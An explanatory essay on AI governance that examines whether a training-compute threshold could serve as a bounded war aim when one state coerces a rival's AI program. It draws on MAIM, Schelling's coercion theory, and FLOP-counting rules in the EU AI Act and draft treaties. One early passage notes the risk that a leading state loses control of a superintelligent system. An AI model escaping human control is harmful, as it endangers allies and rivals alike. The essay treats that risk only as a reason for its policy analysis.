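# Training-compute thresholds as declared end states of coercion against AI programs

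## Coercion against AI programs and how training compute is counted

In coercion against an AI program, one state (the coercer) uses threats, sabotage or limited force to make another (the target) stop or slow its development of advanced AI. The coercer has to decide separately which act will trigger its response (the red line) and which condition it will declare as ending its use of force (the end state).

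One possible end state is a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of calculation that may go into training a single AI model. Regulators already use such thresholds for a milder purpose. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. A coercer would instead announce that its attacks will stop once the target gives up all training above the threshold. No state has publicly made this demand, so the evidence on whether it could work consists of theory, technical estimates, draft agreements and the record of comparable demands about other technologies.

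### Why a state might attack a rival's AI program

Much of the current debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they expect that a state that sees a rival trying to build it alone will sabotage the attempt. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

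Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole possession of superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. The route they consider most plausible is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. Rivals could not rely on the leader's good intentions. In their example, Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system only peacefully. The leader might also lose control of the system, which would harm its allies as well as its rivals. A state that accepts this reasoning has a motive to act before the project is finished. MAIM therefore differs from the nuclear deterrence it is modeled on, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare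 MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program.

The proposal sets out an escalation ladder that begins with espionage, through which a state learns what its rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training process. Open cyberattacks follow, for example on a data center's cooling systems or a nearby power plant. The state can then escalate to physical strikes on the data centers themselves, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating in steps. The target gets a chance to back down at each step, and the coercer, which may not know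 how well the gentler methods work, can find out before trying harsher ones.

Data centers have already been physically attacked, although the known case had little to do with AI development. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third drone damaged a site in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and further harm from the water used to fight the fires. More than six months later, a site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. These were cloud facilities serving banks and other businesses, and Iran struck them in retaliation during a wider war. AI data centers tend to be far larger, which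 makes them easier to hit, and they cost an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. But such strikes do not necessarily stop the computing. Amazon told its customers to move theirs to other regions, so damaging the three buildings did not eliminate the work done there.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, he takes the United States as the leader and China as the coercer. He gives about 70% to the claim that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives about 60% to China attacking effectively enough to delay American AI development by at least six months. If that also happened, he gives about 60% to the United States backing down rather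 than risking a world war. The probability that all three hold is then about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgments, and he treats the claims as largely independent. That assumption is generous because, as he points out, China is less likely to attack if it doubts the United States would back down.

The third claim leaves a gap, because the target can't back down without knowing what backing down consists of. Delaney envisions a negotiated slowdown by both countries but doesn't specify how slow. In their chapter on deterrence and their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say very little about what would end sabotage, though they discuss at length what would provoke it. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest in their later defence, where they present MAIM as a way to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. But that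 is a hope about where the rivalry might lead, and a target under attack could not comply with it. Critics have mostly focused on the vagueness of the red lines that would trigger sabotage.

Without a stopping point, sabotage may become routine. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China commonly settled into sabotaging each other's AI projects while both kept developing AI, only somewhat more slowly. MIRI concedes that the sample is small, and the games are weak evidence about real governments. Still, one would expect this pattern when neither side has said what would satisfy it.

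### What a training run is, and why its compute is the thing to limit

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. A training run sets or substantially changes those numbers. For a language model, it begins with pre-training. A computer has the model predict each next token in a stretch of text (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It does this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds adjust the same parameters, for example by fine-tuning on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores the results.

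Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

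Heim and Koessler give several reasons why compute suits regulators, and most of them also apply to a coercer. First, compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. Second, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, because it has to choose the model's size and the amount of data by then, whereas it learns what the model can do only by testing it during or after training.

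Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, which outsiders can look for. Companies that rent out computing capacity can confirm how much a customer used without revealing the customer's methods. Evasion is also partly self-defeating, since with a given method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A regulator may find this convenient, but it matters more to a coercer, because a target that stays under the limit by running smaller jobs has done at least some of what the coercer wanted.

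The correlation is loose, however. Heim and Koessler write that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger, while some smaller ones could pose a good deal, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, calling training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and rejecting its use for deciding when a risky activity may go ahead. Both works are about regulation, where the recommended use of a compute threshold is as a first filter. Regulators examine a model above the threshold more closely and can relax if it turns out to be harmless. A threshold used as an end state would carry far more weight, because it alone would determine whether the attacks stop or continue, unless the coercer also provides for an evaluation.

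### Two ways of counting

One way to estimate the compute of a run starts from the model. For today's standard language models a common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the steps described above. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another 4. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

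6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these only the parameters in use go into the formula. The developer knows all these quantities, but a foreign government would have to get them from publications, spies or inspectors.

The other estimate starts from the cluster, the group of linked chips on which the run takes place:

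training compute ≈ chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training, would perform about 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second. Over thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, that comes to about 10^25 FLOP.

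Clusters contain different kinds of chips, so analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100. By rated speed, an A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 A100s count as roughly 3,100.

The two methods should agree for the same run. The 70-billion-parameter model above would occupy the 10,000-chip cluster for about 18 days. If a target declared that model and inspectors found that the cluster had been training for two months, about six weeks of training would be unexplained.

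The cluster method suits an outsider, who may be able to estimate the number of chips from purchases, buildings and power supply. Utilisation is much harder to estimate from outside. Over thirty days, the example cluster performs about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and about 1.3 × 10^25 at 50%, so a limit of 10^25 would permit the first run and forbid the second, although both use the same machines for the same time. Heim and Koessler say the exact method of measurement is not critical, because the compute of the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two amounts to about six months of growth. Accepting such an error is reasonable for a regulator deciding whom to send a questionnaire, but less reasonable when the estimate is used to decide whether to resume bombing.

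Time is hard to observe too, and the threshold depends on it. At 40% utilisation, the example cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP on the twenty-ninth day of a run, and a cluster half the size would need about 58 days. The same chips could be used to answer customers' queries for the whole period without training anything. A ceiling on training compute therefore limits what a target does with its machines over weeks or months, but lets it keep them. A limit on capacity is a different instrument. The 2023 American executive order on AI, since revoked, had one reporting requirement for large training runs and another for large clusters, whose capacity it measured in operations per second.

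The two sides would also have to agree on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler prefer to measure pre-training alone. They found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and developers repeat it so often that counting every round would be impractical. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. A target could therefore exceed a limit under the EU's count while staying below it under Heim and Koessler's.

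No existing agreement between the leading AI powers sets a training-compute threshold or a method for counting compute. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure restrains development or comes with verification or enforcement. A coercer would therefore have to choose the threshold and the counting method itself, probably during a crisis. If it then declared "no training run above this number", the target might not know what it had to do for the attacks to end.

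## What makes a war aim credible and bounded

A war aim is what a state wants to achieve before it stops fighting. The aim is bounded if the other side could meet it in full and so remove the reason for further attacks. It is credible if the other side believes that the attacks will continue until it meets the aim and will then stop. Much of the theory about such aims comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the sustained modern study of coercion to his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling was writing about the Cold War, but he discussed at length how hard it is for a target to work out what would satisfy the coercer, and a state told "no training run above this number" faces the same difficulty.

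### Making a rival stop

Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from starting something. Schelling introduced the word "compellence" in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, for threats that aim to make an adversary do something or stop what it is already doing. A state can deter passively, for example by laying a minefield and waiting. To compel, it has to make the first move, and often has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the adversary gives way. It must therefore be able to bear the burden of its own campaign for as long as the pressure takes to work.

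A minefield shows a target where it must stop, but compellent threats usually give only a general direction. Schelling writes that "Stop where you are" is simple, but "Go back" leads to "How far?" He imagines a Western force sent to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. If the Soviets had given way at first, the aim might have grown from the city to the whole of Hungary, and then beyond. Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Once a campaign is under way, surprises tempt the coercer to change its aims.

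A training-compute threshold could be used for deterrence or compellence. If no training run has exceeded the threshold, a threat to attack any state that crosses it is deterrence. If a state is already training above it, attacking to make that state stop is compellence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that deterrence has failed once a state uses force, whereas compellence can include limited force. She also doubts that a state could convey a clear threat against the development of superintelligence, because it can't describe the capability or say what would show that a rival was close to it. A compute threshold avoids part of this difficulty because it refers to a quantity that exists today.

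A coercer's red line and its end state can differ greatly. It might attack when it discovers automated AI research, and stop only when the target has given up all training above some much lower level. MIRI's critique of MAIM lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The other four concern the deterrer's capability, its will, the size of the cost it threatens and the target's responsiveness to costs and benefits. None of the seven concerns how the response would end. This omission does no harm if deterrence works, because the response never begins.

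If a target complies with a compute threshold, the end state becomes a new red line, and the threat to resume the attacks keeps the target below it. Unlike a troop withdrawal, a promise not to run large training jobs has no completion date. Schelling illustrates how awkward this can be with a six-week bombing campaign that is supposed to stop once guerrillas have been quiet for six months. A coercer that demands an end to large runs therefore has to say what evidence will be enough for it to cease fire, and how soon.

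Strategists distinguish denial, which makes a project fail, from punishment, which makes continuing it worse for the target than giving it up. Punishment always needs a demand, because the target must be able to avoid the pain by complying. Denial can sometimes work without one, since, as Schelling observes in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, a country with enough force can disarm or disable an opponent without bargaining. But MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than guarantee its failure, so the coercer would have to attack again whenever the target rebuilt, or turn to punishment by hitting assets unrelated to AI. In both cases it would need an end state in order to stop.

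### Why limits settle on conspicuous points

Enemies who want to keep a war limited have to settle on the same limit, sometimes without being able to talk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) argues that they can often do so by choosing something conspicuous and unique, which he calls a focal point. In an informal experiment, he asked people to imagine commanding opposing forces on a map. Each commander wanted as much land as possible, but both would lose from a clash. Without consulting the other, each had to draw the line his troops would occupy. Fourteen players on each side drew it exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings across the two sides matched. The map also had several roads, but nothing showed which one to choose.

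The chosen point can be unfair, as long as each side expects the other to expect it. In another of the problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without communicating, and most divided it in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to splitting it equally, because income no longer stood out among the other considerations. A numerical limit may be vulnerable in the same way if there are several plausible numbers or ways of counting.

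A proposal can create a focal point. Schelling had a fictional mediator suggest an uneven division of $16 between a man who had lost the money and the man who had found it, and all 15 participants accepted the suggestion. A coercer might hope to create a focal point by announcing a compute threshold, or by borrowing one from existing law, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. But Schelling's participants had no way to make a counteroffer and risked losing the money if they disagreed. A target under attack can propose a different threshold, or test how seriously the coercer takes the first one.

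Schelling expects people to test a limit wherever small breaches shade into large ones. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts to wade, and no single step seems worth a punishment. Limits are harder to erode this way when it is obvious whether someone has crossed them. In the Korean War, for example, American ground forces did not cross the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, and neither side used nuclear weapons.

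Crossing a conspicuous limit can also discredit later promises. In October 1950 American forces crossed the 38th parallel, which had divided North from South Korea before the war. The political scientist Thomas Christensen, cited in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021), argues that the crossing convinced Mao of America's aggressive intent and led him to dismiss its later promises of restraint.

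### The other half of a threat

A threat gives the target a choice only if complying leaves it better off than defying. Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot", works only if the listener believes that he won't be shot if he stops. This implied promise is the assurance. In deterrence, each day that the target holds back and is left alone is further evidence that holding back is safe. In compellence, the target has to give something up before it can find out, so it must already believe that the coercer won't respond to a concession by demanding more.

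A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that punishment would cost the target C and that what the coercer demands is worth V to it. The target expects punishment with probability p if it defies and with probability q if it complies. Complying is then the better choice only if

(p − q) × C > V.

Suppose C = 100, V = 50, p is 80% and q is 10%. The left side is 70, so the target should comply. If the coercer then masses its forces to look more determined, and this raises p to 95% but also q to 50%, the left side falls to 45. The target now does better to defy, although the threat has become more believable. The figures are invented, but the mechanism does not depend on them.

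Theorists have often assumed that q is close to zero, because a coercer that already has what it wanted has no reason to bear the burden of further attacks. In Kydd and McManus's model, from *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) treats the problem as more general. It describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a coercer's threat more credible make its promise of restraint less credible.

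In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly explains why a target might expect punishment even after complying. The coercer may be insincere, as Japan was when it kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. But a sincere coercer can also fail to keep its word. It may have several quarrels with the target and use the same punishment for all of them, so conceding on one does not end the punishment. It may depend on allies or a legislature that want more than it does. Or the target's concession may reveal something the coercer had not known about, leading it to raise its demands.

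Pauly tests the theory on efforts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He uses internal government documents to argue that pressure on South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s failed because demands about nuclear weapons and apartheid were entangled. The country's leaders believed that economic sanctions would continue over apartheid whatever they did about nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid. Four cases, all about nuclear weapons, can't show how often the dilemma decides the outcome, but internal documents are better evidence of what a target feared than its public statements.

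In the figures Pauly collects, American threats have worked 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the counting method, and stronger coercers in general have achieved their compellent aims 36% of the time. Weak assurances may partly explain these low rates. So may selection, since states tend to threaten opponents who have already shown that they won't yield easily.

An experiment by Cebul and colleagues separates the effects more cleanly. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. They randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or demanded more.

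Chinese superiority made the threat more credible, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but reduced confidence that China would hold back if the United States complied, by about 0.2 points. A record of keeping the earlier bargain raised that confidence by about 0.3 points and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, with no detectable effect on the threat's credibility. Chinese superiority also lowered resistance on balance, so the experiment does not support the idea that a coercer's strength usually undermines its coercion. Cebul and colleagues suggest that it might when the threat is already highly credible and extra power can add little. Their respondents were members of the public rather than officials, and they were deciding about another country's islands rather than something their own future security might depend on.

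The fear of further demands could also explain why weak states sometimes refuse even modest requests from much stronger ones. Todd Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011) introduced a dataset for testing ideas about compellence, which researchers had neglected in favour of deterrence. In other work, which Cebul and colleagues summarise, he argues that weak targets resist to gain a reputation for toughness and so discourage the next demand. He finds more resistance when the coercer is nearby, has attacked the target before or can project power over long distances. Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that a target gains nothing by conceding if the demands will keep coming anyway. Sechser acknowledges that his data can't show directly that fear of later demands causes the resistance. On either account, a coercer can't count on a small demand being accepted.

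### When a concession changes the balance of power

The problem is worse if the concession is itself a source of power. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon described this as a commitment problem, in which a deal that shifts the balance of power may be unenforceable because the side that gains strength will later have the means and the incentive to ask for more.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10, so fighting is worth 40 to the target. The coercer proposes a settlement that leaves the target with 60 but requires it to give up an asset that matters in war, which cuts its chance of winning to 20%. Fighting would then be worth only 10 to the target, and the coercer could use a new threat to push it down to that level. If the target expects this to happen soon, it does better to fight now for 40.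 The coercer may be honest when it makes the offer, but its incentives will change once the target has complied.

Pauly gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which lost its border fortifications when it ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938. A reputation for restraint helps less when a concession weakens the target's defenses like this. Cebul and colleagues point out that such a reputation can reduce uncertainty about what a coercer wants, but removes a commitment problem only if the coercer values the reputation more than what it could gain by breaking its word. A ceiling on AI training raises the same problem if the target believes, as Hendrycks and Khoja do, that advanced AI could upset the military balance.

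### Five conditions

None of these scholars offers a complete test for a declared end state, but their work suggests one. A compute threshold would be a bounded war aim if it were:

1. Definite: both sides know in advance what would breach it.
2. Sufficient: once the target has met it, the coercer has no security reason to go on.
3. Durable: the coercer will not need to tighten it later.
4. Verifiable: the coercer can detect a breach early enough to respond.
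5. Final: the target believes that the force will stop and stay stopped.

MIRI's requirements for a red line largely overlap with the conditions that an end state be definite, sufficient and verifiable. Durability and finality matter more for an end state than for a red line, because the target has to give something up in return for a promise about the future.

A demand for withdrawal from occupied territory can meet all five. Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French forces under de Gaulle had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and France intended to annex it. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and this worked. The demand was definite because everyone knew where the valley was. It was sufficient because the quarrel was about the occupation, which withdrawal would end. It was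 durable because the valley's location wouldn't change, so the same line would serve in later years. Allied forces in Italy could easily check whether the troops had gone. And the French had good reason to think the pressure would end, because the United States wanted its ally's army to function.

Aosta was an easy case, because the two countries were allies and Truman withheld supplies rather than using force. Against an enemy, a withdrawal can be just as definite and easy to verify, but the target has more reason to fear that the coercer also wants to weaken or overthrow it.

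A coercer can make up for weakness in some conditions by accepting weakness in others. If it would detect a breach only after several months, it can set the limit far enough below the dangerous level that the target couldn't reach that level in the meantime. The same margin helps if the coercer is unsure where the danger begins. But a lower limit makes the target give up more, which means a larger V in the calculation above, so the target has more reason to resist.

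A limit that will need tightening might still work if the two sides agree in advance on a schedule or formula for revising it. The target would then know about the later reductions when it accepted the first. Without such an agreement, each later reduction would look like a new demand made after the target had already complied. A schedule or formula would make the limit somewhat less definite, especially if it depended on measurements that the two sides could dispute.

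Verification can undermine finality, because inspections that reassure the coercer may also show it what to attack next. Finality is a matter of degree. Pauly notes that targets will accept a larger risk of betrayal to avoid a more severe punishment, so a coercer can offset some doubt about its promise with a harsher threat, as long as the threat doesn't create as much doubt as it offsets.

A coercer has no comparable way to make up for an insufficient limit. If meeting the threshold would leave the coercer in serious danger, it would still have a reason to attack, and the target could work this out. The target would then have little reason to believe that compliance would end the attacks, however precise the threshold and however good the inspections.

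## What a compute threshold would forbid

A definite compute threshold needs a number and a rule for counting toward it. Published proposals for banning large training runs differ on the number by a factor of a thousand. The counting rule is also unsettled. MIRI, which advocates one such ban, concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities.

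### Limits in proposals and laws

The strictest limit comes from MIRI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training, meaning any further training after pre-training, would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval in advance.

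*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, and a developer that crosses it draws closer scrutiny. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the same figure as an outright prohibition, even though the two papers share an author. Its comparison includes two proposals that would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP and ban only runs above 10^27: *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which Anthony Aguirre has since revised.

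Two existing laws use similar thresholds to impose duties on developers, but neither forbids a training run of any size. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's risks, but may contest the classification (European Commission, 2025, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires developers to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

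| Proposal or law | Training compute | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Scrutiny or a ban, depending on the reading |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | Ban, with licences required from 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Ban, with licences required from 10^25 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification and risk management |
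| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports |

At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three days but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. A cluster ten times as large would still need more than nine months to reach 10^27.

The leading models are already far above the lower limits. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted around 20 models over 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and knew of none over 10^26. Epoch AI, a research institute, has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year after that, they passed 10^27 early in 2026.

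Nobody can confirm this from public evidence, because most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of training data. Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 in *Old/New*, but warns that the figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change. A coercer that announced a limit of 10^27 in October 2026 might therefore not know whether it was deterring the target from crossing the line or compelling it to retreat. A limit of 10^24 or 10^25 would clearly compel a retreat, because any leading AI power would have to give up training at a scale it has used for years.

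### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but by the time anyone could test for dangerous capabilities, a dangerous model would already exist. A compute limit can apply before the model exists, but setting one requires knowing how much compute is too much, and MIRI admits that "nobody knows" how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. Scaling laws don't provide that number, because they forecast a model's prediction error, which doesn't translate directly into an ability such as doing research, and because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

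MIRI responds to this ignorance by setting the limit low. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, and it expects one or two years to pass before any agreement takes effect, during which better methods would make a run of 10^24 FLOP more powerful. Monitors would notice a run on 100,000 chips much more easily than one on 1,000, which favours a higher limit, but MIRI gives this little weight.

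The limit would have forbidden many models that MIRI itself doesn't consider dangerous in the relevant sense. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A training run at the limit costs around a million dollars, which many companies and universities can afford.

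MIRI calls its thresholds a best guess and says it isn't tied to them. It describes 10^24 as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence below that level with the methods available when the agreement begins. That position is reasonable for opening a negotiation but awkward for a coercer, which has to persuade the target that it will be attacked for exceeding this number, and not one ten times higher or lower. The threshold can still be definite even if it isn't correct, provided that both sides count compute in the same way.

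### What goes into the total

**Later training.** Heim and Koessler preferred to leave fine-tuning out because it added so little compute, but in 2024 they noted an exception, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Reinforcement learning has made the question of whether to count later training more pressing for language models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training models to reason turns compute into capability at a different rate from pre-training, so two models with the same total compute may differ a good deal in what they can do.

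California's law and the European Commission count later training, such as fine-tuning, toward the total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that American regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain, of about 2%, once it reached 14.4%. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned with another 1.2 × 10^24 would exceed a limit of 10^25 if all training counted, but not under the 15% rule.

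In reinforcement learning, developers often train a separate "reward model" to score the main model's attempts. The Commission does not count the compute used to train reward models toward the total, even though the main model learns from their scores.

**Existing models.** A target might resume training a model that it had begun before the ultimatum. The Commission adds any compute a developer later uses on its model to that model's total. If a coercer adopted that rule with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, any update to a model already trained with 2 × 10^25 would be a breach. If the coercer counted only compute used after the ultimatum, the target could put almost another 10^25 into its best existing model. Scher and colleagues take a middle course. They classify any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and allow up to 10^23 for it.

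Their definitions still don't specify when successive rounds of post-training count toward a single total. A target could run twenty rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each and claim that every one stayed within the limit. It could also use model expansion, which means adding parameters to a finished model and training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

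Under the draft treaty, a run spread over several data centers is still one run, since all the machines adjust the same parameters. A model made by combining the parameters of two separately trained models, for example by averaging them, is harder to classify. If two laboratories each used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original models, neither run would break a limit of 10^25, but the Commission would assign the merged model the sum, 1.2 × 10^25.

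EU law also assigns responsibility for a model that several companies have worked on. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes responsible for it once the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. A coercer would hold the target state responsible for all the companies instead of dividing duties among them, so it would need to say when their separate efforts count as one.

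**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The Commission counts the compute used to generate that text, even if the developer discards some of it. If a model produces 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A laboratory near the limit could therefore lower its total by publishing its data.

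**Arithmetic.** An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the 10,000-chip cluster's monthly total of about 10^25 operations would double if it trained at 8 bits. The Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues' treaty counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Both rules give the same total for 8-bit training, but the treaty gives a higher one for 32-bit training. A demand that mentions only floating-point operations would leave out integer arithmetic, which is why the American executive order of 2023 named both.

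Smaller conventions also affect the reported total. Epoch AI counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but some of its sources count the pair as one, which halves the total. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. The Commission doesn't count the repeated work, but an outsider who estimates compute from how busy the chips are would include it. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 operations when the true total was slightly over 10^25.

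### One project and two totals

Reasonable ways of counting a model's training compute differ most when the model was made by distillation. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student", which is then more capable than if it had been trained on ordinary data. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten.

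Suppose a coercer has demanded an end to all training above 10^25 FLOP, and a laboratory in the target state carries out this project:

1. It trains a teacher with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. The teacher writes 5 trillion tokens of text, which the laboratory keeps private. Writing takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of 10^24.
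3. The laboratory selects the best of this text, mixes it with other data and trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This takes 3 × 10^24.

The Commission's rules explicitly exclude the compute used to train a teacher from the student's total. That total is therefore 4 × 10^24, which covers the student's own training and generating the text. The teacher counts as a separate model, with 7.2 × 10^24. Both are below the limit, and the laboratory can say it has complied with the only detailed official method available.

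*Keep the Future Human* proposes a much broader rule. Aguirre would count every earlier computation whose result could have changed the model's output, and would presume such a connection unless there is a clear reason to rule it out. The teacher's training shaped the text, and the text shaped the student, so all three steps count. The total is 1.12 × 10^25, which puts the target in breach. An intelligence agency that watched the data center from outside and multiplied chips by time would get about the same figure, but couldn't tell whether the machines had done one large job or three smaller ones.

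*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Casper and colleagues, starts from the principle that a developer should count all the compute used in a project. This would include the teacher's compute here, since the laboratory trained the teacher for the purpose. If the teacher were an older model from another company, whether to count its compute would depend on where the project began.

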